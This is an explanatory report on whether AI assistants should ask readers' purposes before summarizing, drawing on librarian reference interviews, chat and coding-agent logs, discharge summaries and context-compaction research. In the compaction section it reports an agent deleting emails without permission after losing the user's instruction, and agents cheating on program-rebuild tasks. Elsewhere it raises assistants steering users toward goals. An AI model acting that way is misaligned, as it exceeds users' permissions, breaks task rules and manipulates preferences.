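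These results do not prove that real people respond this way. Kim and colleagues wrote the rule that a simulated user cannot answer an open question about an undiscovered intent, so the failure of open questions partly follows from the design. The trained Llama stayed 2.8 to 4.4 points ahead of the best alternative when they replaced the language model behind the simulated user and changed other settings. However, every version kept that rule. A more independent check used *CollabLLM*'s simulated users, who know what they want. The trained Llama did best with them too, so learning to offer options did not make it worse at helping users with a settled goal.

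A higher discovery score also did not always lead to a better result. For stories, training raised Llama's discovery score by about four points, but the trained model's final stories met slightly fewer of the specific requirements than the untrained model's (28.4% versus 30.0%).

### Seventy-five people writing with the model

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen: ordinary, instructed or trained. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the model. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary version and 72% for the instructed one. With about 25 people per version, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. People who used the trained version were also more satisfied with their final texts, spent less time on average, and were already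 more satisfied after three turns.

Some participants felt that the trained model had "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or too standard. Participants who used the instructed version complained that it wasted time before starting, which is consistent with the simulation's finding that questions can delay someone who needs to see a draft.

The researchers also checked whether people keep the intents they discover, as the simulated user always does. Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal, such as asking for fantasy and later for a story grounded in reality. But the task took about 15 minutes on average and the poem had no lasting consequences for the participants, whereas a buyer has months to change their mind.

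### Discovering a goal or being given one

Kim and colleagues concede that real people may start with no direction and construct their intents during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. The simulated user cannot form intents this way, because its tree is complete before the first message. An assistant can uncover "cat" only if "cat" is already in the tree, so training cannot detect or discourage steering.

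With real people, it is hard to distinguish discovering a goal from adopting one the assistant suggested. Someone who discovers that they wanted a restrained essay and someone who adopts that idea because the assistant offered it may both be satisfied and feel that the assistant understood them. Asking them would not settle which happened, because earlier research mentioned by Chen and colleagues found that people can explain choices they did not make.

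In the stocking experiment, the position of an option influenced what shoppers chose, which suggests that the order of options can steer people unintentionally. More reassuringly, Li and colleagues saw no shift in how people judged the test cases when they compared those a model had interviewed with those who had written a paragraph. But they compared the share of each group that answered yes, which would miss shifts in opposite directions. Many people also already have views about stealing bread, and the danger of steering people is greatest when they have no view.

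An experiment could test whether people discover their goals or construct them by varying what they see first. People who are vaguely thinking about a house would see one of two drafts, written for a family home or for a house to let. Later, everyone would see both drafts and say what they want. If people only discover goals they were already disposed toward, the draft they saw first should make no difference by then. If 60% of those who saw the letting draft first want to let, but only 40% of the others do, the order determined the goal of at least one person in five. Researchers would have to compare the groups after everyone has seen both drafts, because before then, people who had not seen the letting draft might not have discovered that goal yet.

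The researchers should also ask people about their goals again some weeks later, without offering any drafts. A goal that disappears once the assistant is gone was probably not strongly held. One that lasts could have come from either the person or the assistant, since people can become attached to an idea that someone else gave them.

Helping people construct their preferences is not always harmful. Slovic cites a proposal that people who survey the public on the value of the environment should work openly as "architects" who help build a defensible answer, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argues that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains treatments to them, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating the patients. A buyer who had never considered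 letting may be glad of the idea. The risk is greater if the assistant belongs to an estate agent, who profits when someone unsure about moving decides to buy.

### Two drafts instead of a question

For a reader who cannot yet name a decision, a summarizer could write two short drafts for different purposes. Someone who is only thinking about moving might see one draft labeled "If you are buying", which says the foundation is failing, and another labeled "If you are renting", which says the heating is sound. The labels are important because the reader cannot judge a summary's fit the way they would judge an essay's tone, so they have to recognize which purpose is theirs.

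Showing drafts also protects readers who would have answered a question wrongly. A tenant with an option to buy might answer "renting" and never learn about the foundation, but would see it if shown both drafts. In the house example, two one-sentence drafts give every reader the fact they need. If reading the second takes an effort of 1.4, as in the earlier example of a longer summary, the average is 7 − 1.4 = 5.6. Asking averages 4.5 at the error rates from the product search, and 6 if every answer is correct.

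This advantage shrinks when there are more findings and more kinds of reader. The assistant has to choose which two purposes to show, and readers may settle for one of them because it was offered. The assistant can reduce this influence by varying the order of the drafts and adding an open reply such as "something else", but readers who have not yet formed a goal are the least likely to choose that reply.

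## Observation of librarians and of assistants in use

Librarians often meet people who ask for something other than what they need. Many respond to a request by asking questions, a practice called the *reference interview*, which librarians have written about since the nineteenth century. Researchers and AI companies have begun to count how often assistants respond to requests with questions.

### Why librarians ask

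In October 1876, at the Philadelphia meeting where librarians founded the American Library Association, Samuel Swett Green of Worcester, Massachusetts, argued that readers needed personal help as well as catalogs. *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer* (Goldin, 2026) retells some of his examples, including a schoolboy researching the Suez Canal and a board of trade considering whether to bring the metric system into common use. Green noticed that scholars asked confidently for what they wanted, while schoolchildren and people of humble standing needed encouragement, so he expected the librarian to start the conversation. An assistant that waits for users to say why they are asking probably also serves confident people best.

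Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, explained why a first request is a poor guide to what someone needs. He distinguished four levels of need, which the tenant in the house example could pass through like this:

1. The *visceral need* is a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to put into words. The tenant feels uneasy about the house.
2. The *conscious need* is a rambling description in the person's mind. The tenant wonders whether the house will be cold, what heating it would cost, and whether to keep looking.
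3. The *formalized need* is a clear statement, such as "Should I take this house for the winter?"
4. The *compromised need* is the question recast to suit what the person expects the system to deliver, such as "Summarize this inspection report in one sentence."

By the fourth level, the request no longer mentions the decision. Before searching, Taylor's librarian works back from the request to the formalized need, and sometimes to the conscious need.

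Taylor based his account of the interview on taped conversations, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, with librarians at specialist libraries and information centers. He chose them because their visitors were motivated and asked substantive questions, whereas public and university libraries had less staff time for each request. The four levels came from his earlier work, not from these conversations. Taylor wrote that no quantitative data on the process existed. His paper therefore records what experienced librarians believed about their work, and does not test whether asking led to better results.

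These librarians tried to learn five things: the subject, the purpose, the person's background, how the request fitted the library's files, and what kind of answer the person would accept. Taylor thought purpose was probably the most critical. One request for a directory address turned into a search on molds, and a request to check whether a place existed turned into a search on rat repellents.

Taylor also observed that people often cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it. If that holds for summaries, a reader who couldn't list the relevant findings in an inspector's report could still say they are thinking of renting. He thought a librarian who doesn't ask about purpose assumes that the visitor knows what they want, knows more than the librarian, and knows how to search for it. A structural engineer who asks for particular measurements might meet all three conditions,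 but few house buyers would.

Sometimes the person at the desk does not know the purpose of the request. One of Taylor's librarians described a researcher sent by a vice president, who might be highly competent but have no idea why the vice president wanted the information. The librarian then had to bring the vice president into the conversation without embarrassing the researcher. Someone who asks an assistant to summarize a report for their boss or their mother is in the same position. They can't give a good answer to "What are you deciding?", but the assistant could suggest passing the question on to the person who will read the summary.

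Another librarian doubted that people would sort through raw material themselves. When engineers received several papers with conflicting values for the same property, the librarian estimated that only 1% evaluated the experiments behind them. Others took the first value in the pile, averaged them all, or picked the one that suited them. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on a link to the full report to protect readers from a poor summary.

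### Asking about the situation instead of the topic

In 1980, the information scientist Nicholas Belkin coined the term *anomalous state of knowledge* for the condition of someone who senses a gap in what they know but cannot say what would fill it. A university lecture, *CS 6210* (2003), defines it as a state in which the user is "unable to specify precisely what is needed". Pressing such a person to be more precise is unlikely to help. Their difficulty is similar to that of the simulated writers who could not answer questions about intents they had not yet discovered.

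*Neutral questioning*, which Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney published in 1986, offers a way around this. As Goldin explains, instead of guessing at the topic, the librarian finds out what led to the request and how the person plans to use what they learn. "Do you want the structural findings or the heating?" is a guess at the topic. A neutral version would be "What led you to this report, and what will you do once you've read the summary?"

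Like any open question, this one allows for readers the assistant has not considered, and it is less likely to push an undecided reader toward one of two options. Readers describing their situation may also mention facts whose importance they have missed. A buyer who has never thought of renting out the house might mention a job abroad that starts in two years, and the assistant could then consider that option for them. However, describing a situation takes a longer answer and more effort than writing "buying".

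According to Goldin, Dewdney's field research found that librarians trained in the method gave library users more helpful answers. This is better evidence for asking than Taylor's conversations, because it compares the results of trained and untrained librarians. But a helpful answer can still leave out something that matters to a later choice.

Under the American Library Association's guidelines for reference staff, last revised in 2023, librarians should restate the question, have the person confirm it, and check at the end that the person's need has been met. Restating the question would work well for summaries, because readers can recognize when their purpose has been misunderstood. The final check would work less well, because readers may not know what the summary left out. A buyer who has read only "The heating is sound" may sincerely reply that the summary covered everything.

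### Chat assistants mostly answer

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label each turn in conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The assistants, which ran on older OpenAI models, clarified in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users.

A rate of 2% is not necessarily too low. Shaikh and colleagues also labeled conversations in which a person played the assistant, and that person clarified in 2% of turns too. The larger difference was in follow-up questions, which build on what someone has said to get more information. Users asked 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the assistant when the assistant was a person, and 15.6 times as many when it was a chatbot. A question about purpose could count as either a clarification or a follow-up, so the clarification rate alone understates how differently people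 and chatbots behaved. Any direct comparison is rough because the tasks differed across the three sets of conversations.

The chatbots gave users more than they had asked for in 45% of turns, while the people playing assistants did so in 5%. An assistant can cover several possible purposes in a long answer without asking which one the user has, but not in a one-sentence summary.

Users then did much of the work of correcting misunderstandings. In the chatbot conversations, they restated or corrected a request in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% when a person was the assistant. WildChat users with several sessions began 10.7% of them by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. After a user corrected something, the next turn was more likely to contain another correction.

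In a project that Anthropic hosted, researchers at Stanford University analyzed conversations with its assistant Claude from April and May 2026. They found that people commonly ran into friction, and that seeing a first attempt often pushed them to clarify what they wanted. Over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. But people correct a first attempt only if they can see its faults, and a misleading summary may look complete.

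### Deep research asks in one product and not in another

According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions to confirm the user's goals before it starts a deep research task. It also shows a research plan that the user can edit. The user can interrupt the research to change its focus.

Developers who build on OpenAI's research models do not, by default, get the clarifying questions that ChatGPT users get. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide to an older developer interface, describes three steps in the ChatGPT version. One model generates questions for the user about context, such as preferences and goals. A model then rewrites the request and the answers as detailed instructions, and the research model carries them out. The developer interface includes only the research step. Its models are meant to be given complete instructions, and they start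 work on whatever they receive without requesting missing information.

A developer who wants clarifying questions has to add another model to ask them. Luo and colleagues did this for the comparison of research agents described earlier, using GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's suggested prompt, while the Qwen agent came with its own clarification module. Two products built on the same research model can therefore differ in whether they ask the reader what the report is for.

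OpenAI's sample prompt for the rewriting step tells the model to treat details the user has not given as open-ended and not to invent them. This stops it from assuming that every reader is a buyer. But if the rewritten prompt leaves the purpose open, the research model in the next step still has to choose what to include without knowing what the reader needs it for.

The editable plan resembles a practice of Taylor's librarians, who might make a brief search after some discussion and then return to ask, "Is this what you mean?" A plan likewise gives people something to react to, which may suit those who could not answer an open question. If an assistant proposed to summarize only the heating, windows and insulation sections of an inspector's report, a buyer could notice that the structure was missing before reading a finished summary that might reassure them. A first-time buyer might not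 notice, because a list of topics helps only readers who know what should be on it.

### When a coding agent stops to ask

The most detailed figures on agents in use come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes an analysis of 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude sorted the sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a later post on agents, Anthropic added that people interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones.

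Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for stopping. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
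| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague request, and these probably mostly concerned what the software should do. At least 44% were to request test results, access or approval, which reveal little about the user's purpose. An agent that stops often may therefore never ask what the user will do with the result. In the largest group of stops, the agent offered a choice between approaches, which is closer to showing a reader two drafts.

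In nearly a third of the interruptions, people gave the agent context or corrections it lacked. Some of them may have had information that a question would have brought out earlier, but others were probably reacting to a mistake nobody could have predicted.

Claude Code asks more questions on more complex tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is uncertain. Anthropic warns against reading too much into this, because the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The number of questions also depends on product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code shows its whole plan for approval before acting. Anthropic introduced Plan Mode partly because people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. For the same reason, adding questions can make each one less useful. Training also affects the number, because Anthropic places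 Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming.

Results from an independent dataset are less favorable. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while people interrupted it more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agent stopped so much less often than Anthropic had reported.

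Several differences could explain this. The developers in *SWE-chat* work on public projects and adopted a new logging tool early, so they may give clearer instructions or simpler tasks than the average user. The studies also cover different periods, and Anthropic's reasons for stopping include requests for passwords and approval, which a stricter count of clarifying questions might leave out. Until someone applies the same definition to both sets of logs, the safest conclusion is that the agent asks in a small minority of turns, and more often when the task is complex.

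In *SWE-chat*, people more often waited for the agent to finish before objecting. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. Late correction works reasonably well for software because a developer can run the program and see it fail. Anthropic similarly warns that its findings may not carry over to law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

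### How people respond when asked

The largest study of responses to clarifying questions predates chat assistants. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) examined logs of 74.6 million appearances of a panel in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The panel shows a question above the search results, with up to five answers to click.

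Questions about purpose, such as "What are you trying to do?" and "Who are you shopping for?", drew far more clicks than general questions such as "What would you like to know about this?" The gap between the best and worst common wordings was as large as 500%. But Bing asked the specific questions only where they fitted the search, so part of the gap may come from the searches rather than the wording. Zamani and colleagues also published click rates only relative to the average, so most people could have ignored even a question that got five times the clicks of another.

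People who had typed a full question clicked on the panel 64% more often than those who had typed something else. This is encouraging for chat assistants, whose users tend to write in sentences. The panel did worst on searches with several distinct meanings, where it drew less than half as many clicks as on searches covering several aspects of one subject. Zamani and colleagues suggest that the top result often already matched the most common meaning, so people went straight to it.

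Skipping the question can therefore be sensible. A summarizer could give everyone the sentence about the foundation and put an optional question above it, "Are you renting?", with a button. Only tenants would need to click, so the average would be 6.6, the same as when every tenant objected to a wrong summary, compared with 6 when everyone has to answer. Seeing the button would also remind tenants that there is something to object to. If most tenants skip the question too, the advantage disappears.

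The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* points out that whether people can skip a question depends on the interface. Someone looking at a page of search results can ignore it, but someone using a voice assistant may have to deal with it before hearing anything else. The survey also describes research on written exchanges in which people reply at different times, where the person who posted the original request was very likely to answer a question meant to resolve an ambiguity. That person has nothing to read while waiting and may feel obliged to reply to whoever asked, so a chat assistant should not count on the same response.

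### Whether the stated goal was the real one

Usage logs allow a rough check of two quantities in the house calculations. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a classifier labeled 7.7% of sessions as having no clear goal. If the same share of readers had no decision in mind yet (*m*), asking would bring an average of 7 − 2.8 × 0.077 = 6.8, only slightly below the 7 for a group in which every reader has one. The share is probably higher for summaries, because people usually open a coding tool to get something done but may open an inspector's report out of curiosity.

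Some users also changed their goals partway through a session. Baumann and colleagues classed the user as this kind of "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. These figures don't include users who changed their minds after the session ended, as a tenant might when the landlord later offers to sell.

No log of this kind can supply the error rate, *e*. If a reader answers "renting", receives the heating sentence and says thank you, the record looks the same whether they later rent the house or buy it. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not observe real-world outcomes or directly observe whether people got what they wanted. It instead measures success by evidence within the session, such as passing tests or a user's explicit approval. Signs of satisfaction in a log are also ambiguous. Quick reading does not reliably show that a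 reader found what they needed, since Zheng and colleagues found that people who have answered clarifying questions spend less time reviewing faulty answers as well as correct ones.

Comparing sessions with and without questions can even make asking look harmful when it helps, because agents ask more on difficult tasks. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 hard tasks and 1,000 easy ones, and asks a question in 20% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. Asking raises the success rate from 50% to 55% on hard tasks and from 90% to 95% on easy ones. Overall, 68% of the sessions with a question succeed, compared with 71% of those without.

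A company could avoid this problem by choosing at random which users its assistant asks. To learn about decisions, it would also have to ask the same users some months later what they had done. For example, an assistant on a property website could ask a random half of its users what they were deciding before it summarized an inspection report. The following year, it could ask all of them whether they had bought the property, rented it or turned it down, and what they wished they had known. From the answers, the company could learn how often the stated purpose matched the eventual choice, and whether users who had been asked were less likely to regret their choice.

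## Evidence from summaries used again for another decision

A tenant who truthfully says they are deciding whether to rent gets the sentence about the heating, and may rely on it again when the landlord offers to sell. Clinicians also routinely reuse discharge summaries that hospital doctors wrote earlier, and AI agents routinely summarize their own work and continue from the summary.

### Discharge summaries

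A discharge summary describes a hospital stay, including the diagnoses, the treatment and what should happen next. The family doctor who reads it usually was not there and may face a decision the hospital doctor never considered.

Kripalani, LeFevre and colleagues (2007) reviewed earlier studies of these handovers in *Deficits in Communication and Information Transfer Between Hospital-Based and Primary Care Physicians*. Depending on the study, diagnostic test results were missing from 33% to 63% of summaries, and follow-up plans from 2% to 43%. About 65% did not mention tests with pending results.

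Hospitals could have foreseen most of these needs. A doctor who orders a test knows that someone will have to read the result, so a fixed heading for pending tests would help without anyone asking the later reader what they need. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a system that takes this approach, using templates to draft sections such as "plan and requested actions". But a template covers only needs common enough to have their own heading.

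Language models also leave things out. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital, each pair with one by a physician and one by GPT-4o. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which. They rated the two about equally correct, but GPT-4o's summaries had a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the physicians'. GPT-4o's summaries were also shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 204.

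Twenty of GPT-4o's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked the course of the illness, nine lacked the management plan, and seven lacked further diagnostic results. Clinicians also omit information. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, raters preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less.

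The Dutch raters did not see the patients' full records, so they could notice a fact that only one of the two summaries mentioned, but probably not one that both left out. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also often read summaries without the full record. This makes the ratings realistic, but it also means a summary can look complete and still lack what a later decision needs. The study did not follow the patients, so it doesn't show whether any omission changed their care.

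### Agents that work from their own summaries

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's record of messages, files and results approaches that limit, the software has a model summarize it, and the agent continues from the summary. This process, called *context compaction*, lets researchers observe both what a summary loses and what its reader does next.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction not to act, and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't. In one session,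 the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which gave the agent no indication that it needed permission.

Repeated compaction loses more information. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no deriving the new program from the old one. On average, an agent's first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, its tenth 1.9, and its thirtieth 2.7, even though the summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, from 0.5 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The missing rules did not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

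Scores on the tasks themselves fell much less. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether they compacted early and often or late and rarely. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agents having a fixed goal and files they could reread at any time. A summary can therefore work well for its original task but leave out information that matters for other decisions.

The researchers found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. The summaries lost 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of their limits on what to change.

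In these experiments, the users had already stated what mattered, and the summaries lost it. An assistant that asks about a reader's purpose could lose the answer in the same way.

In another case, the agent needed its notes for tasks it had not yet seen. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that used everyday apps such as email, with a model rewriting all its notes at each step. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, roughly 14,000 words, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any notes. The researchers call this *context collapse*, though a single case doesn't show how often it happens. Their method stores the notes as separate items and changes only a few at a time, so no single rewrite can erase everything.

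Even a full document can deteriorate while an assistant works on it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields and then reverse each edit. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merged the files back in date order. A perfect model would have restored the original. After ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the damage across models came from occasional large failures rather than many small ones.

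The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the stronger ones mostly altered it. An altered figure is probably harder to notice than a missing page. Newer models may do better, since OpenAI's GPT-4o preserved 15% of the content and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 72%. Even so, anyone who may reuse a summary should keep an untouched original, because an edited copy may no longer contain the fact they need.

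### Why no question could have named the later need

The tenant could not have told the assistant about a purchase before the landlord offered to sell. If the next reader is someone else, such as an insurer, the assistant could not have asked them what they needed to decide.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation as a game. One player sees all the facts and writes a message of limited length. An opponent chooses a question only after the message is written, and the answer has to come from the message alone. The paper proves that the shortest adequate message is exactly as long as the one needed in a well-studied mathematical problem, in which one person sends another a single message without knowing what the recipient has to work out. Known limits for that problem therefore also apply to summaries.

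The length of a summary limits how well it can serve a later decision. Suppose an inspector's report has 30 findings, each equally likely to be good or bad, and a later decision depends on one of them, picked at random. With a summary that reports three findings, the reader gets the right answer 55% of the time, because they have to guess about the other 27. To reach 90%, any summary needs at least as much information as 16 yes-or-no facts, more than half of the report. Asking readers about today's decision reduces that amount only if their answer helps to predict the later one.

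Some needs are more common than others, so an assistant can write a better summary by covering the most common ones. But agents' summaries do not reliably do this. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that what they keep depends on what the summarizer considers important at the time, which may not be what the agent needs later.

A summary can fail even when the summarizer knows how it will be used. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the result would be used only to check whether particular items were on the list. The answers were close to random guesses, while a standard data structure of the same size made far fewer errors. Few readers, however, need a summary for this kind of lookup.

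### Links back to the source

A summary that leaves out a fact the reader needs for a later decision can still help the reader find it in the source. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) linked each phrase of a summary to the passage it came from. Pointing at a phrase highlights that passage in the source, which appears beside the summary.

In a test of the links, 20 people answered questions about medical notes. When the summary contained an error, people answered correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without. When experts had verified the summary, the figures were 90% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all questions, the links cut average answering time from 2.5 to 1.4 minutes.

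But a phrase link can only start from something the summary mentions. A tenant who points at "The heating is sound" sees the inspector's remarks on the heating and nothing about the foundation. A more useful feature for finding omissions lets readers hold down a key to highlight every source passage the summary covers, so they can see what it leaves out. This should work for a 300-word medical note, the typical length in the study, but a one-sentence summary of a long inspection report would leave nearly all of the report unhighlighted.

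Good links also take work. Experts reviewed 159 links produced by a language model and judged 129 completely correct and 12 wrong. Checking one short summary and its links took an expert 10 to 25 minutes.

Access to the source may not help unless the reader knows when to use it. Salle and colleagues saved an agent's full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did not clearly improve results on any of the three sets of tasks, perhaps because the goal never changed and the agents rarely needed old details. *Slipstream* (2026) also points out that an agent with everything in storage still has to choose what to retrieve. Similarly, the tenant has to suspect a problem with the foundation before looking it up.

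### A label with the purpose and the gaps

A label can give readers a reason to check the original. The tenant's summary could end with "This summary was written for a winter tenant and does not cover the structure, wiring or drains."

In the house example, a tenant who later buys the house because the summary mentions no problems loses 2 on average. If the label leads them to open the full report, they get 7 minus the 2 in effort, or 5. If only half of these tenants act on the label, the average is 1.5. Compared with losing 2, that makes the label worth 3.5 each time a later decision arises.

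One label also covers many omissions. In the earlier example, 30 findings were omitted, and each had a 5% chance of mattering later. A reader therefore faces 1.5 such decisions on average, so the label is worth 5.25.

A label may disappear when someone summarizes the summary. The label resembles the limits on what an agent may change, which were among the instructions that compaction lost most often in SWE-chat. Storing the label separately is safer. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list any lasting instructions, and attach the list after compaction. The lists kept over 90% of the instructions, while ordinary compaction kept 17% on average. In multiple-choice tests, a model that received the list followed the instructions 93% to 96% of the time.

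Software could label every copy of a summary with the original reader's stated purpose, but people might still ignore the label. They might also misjudge which gaps in the summary matter. For example, a first-time home buyer might misjudge how much it matters that a summary "does not cover the drains."

### Asking again

When someone reopens a summary, the assistant could ask, "Are you still deciding whether to rent?" A tenant who is now thinking of buying would say no and get a new summary written from the full report.

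Summarizing a document of ordinary length is cheap. Tirmazi and colleagues give Claude Fable 5's prices as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so a one-sentence summary of a 30,000-token report costs about 30 cents. But for an agent with a history of 800,000 tokens, they estimate that a new 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, which is why most agents continue from the old summary.

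The main burden on readers is answering the same question every time, even when nothing has changed. The assistant could reduce this by asking only after a long gap or when a new request does not fit the earlier purpose.

In the inbox experiment, when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13. Reminders therefore help, though the agent did not always obey them. The researchers knew when a reminder was needed, but an assistant may not know when someone is using its summary for a new decision. It has no chance to ask again if a tenant has printed the summary, and a family doctor may never have used the hospital's assistant. Even someone who returns to the assistant may say that nothing has changed because they haven't yet thought of the option that will matter.

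### A longer summary in layers

A longer summary can help even if nobody notices that the purpose has changed, especially when the reader is an agent. In work on context collapse, Zhang and colleagues argue that language models do better with long, detailed notes and can pick out what is relevant themselves, whereas people often benefit from short ones. For people, each added finding has to be worth the effort of reading it, as in the calculation based on Kreps. Even with 40 bullet points, financial summaries still flipped decisions more often than rereading did.

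Layered summaries let people skip most of the added text. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a scientific paper as short summaries of its sections, which readers can open to reach summaries of the paragraphs and then the original text. Five graduate researchers read one paper this way and another as an ordinary PDF. On average, they found information more easily with the layers and rated the work as less demanding, but some had trouble finding specific details. Five people are too few to establish how well layers work, though the study can suggest problems to look for.

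In *TreeReader*, the model writes each upper layer from the summaries below it instead of from the source. This is likely a problem because a fact missing from a paragraph's summary cannot appear higher up, and each step can lose more information, as in repeated compaction.

Readers also use the top layer to decide which sections to open. If an inspection report's top layer says "Structure: several findings", a tenant who is now thinking of buying may not open that section. A safer top layer would give the most serious finding in each section, taken directly from the report, such as "Structure: the foundation is failing." This takes one line per section, and the reader doesn't have to know in advance which section will matter.
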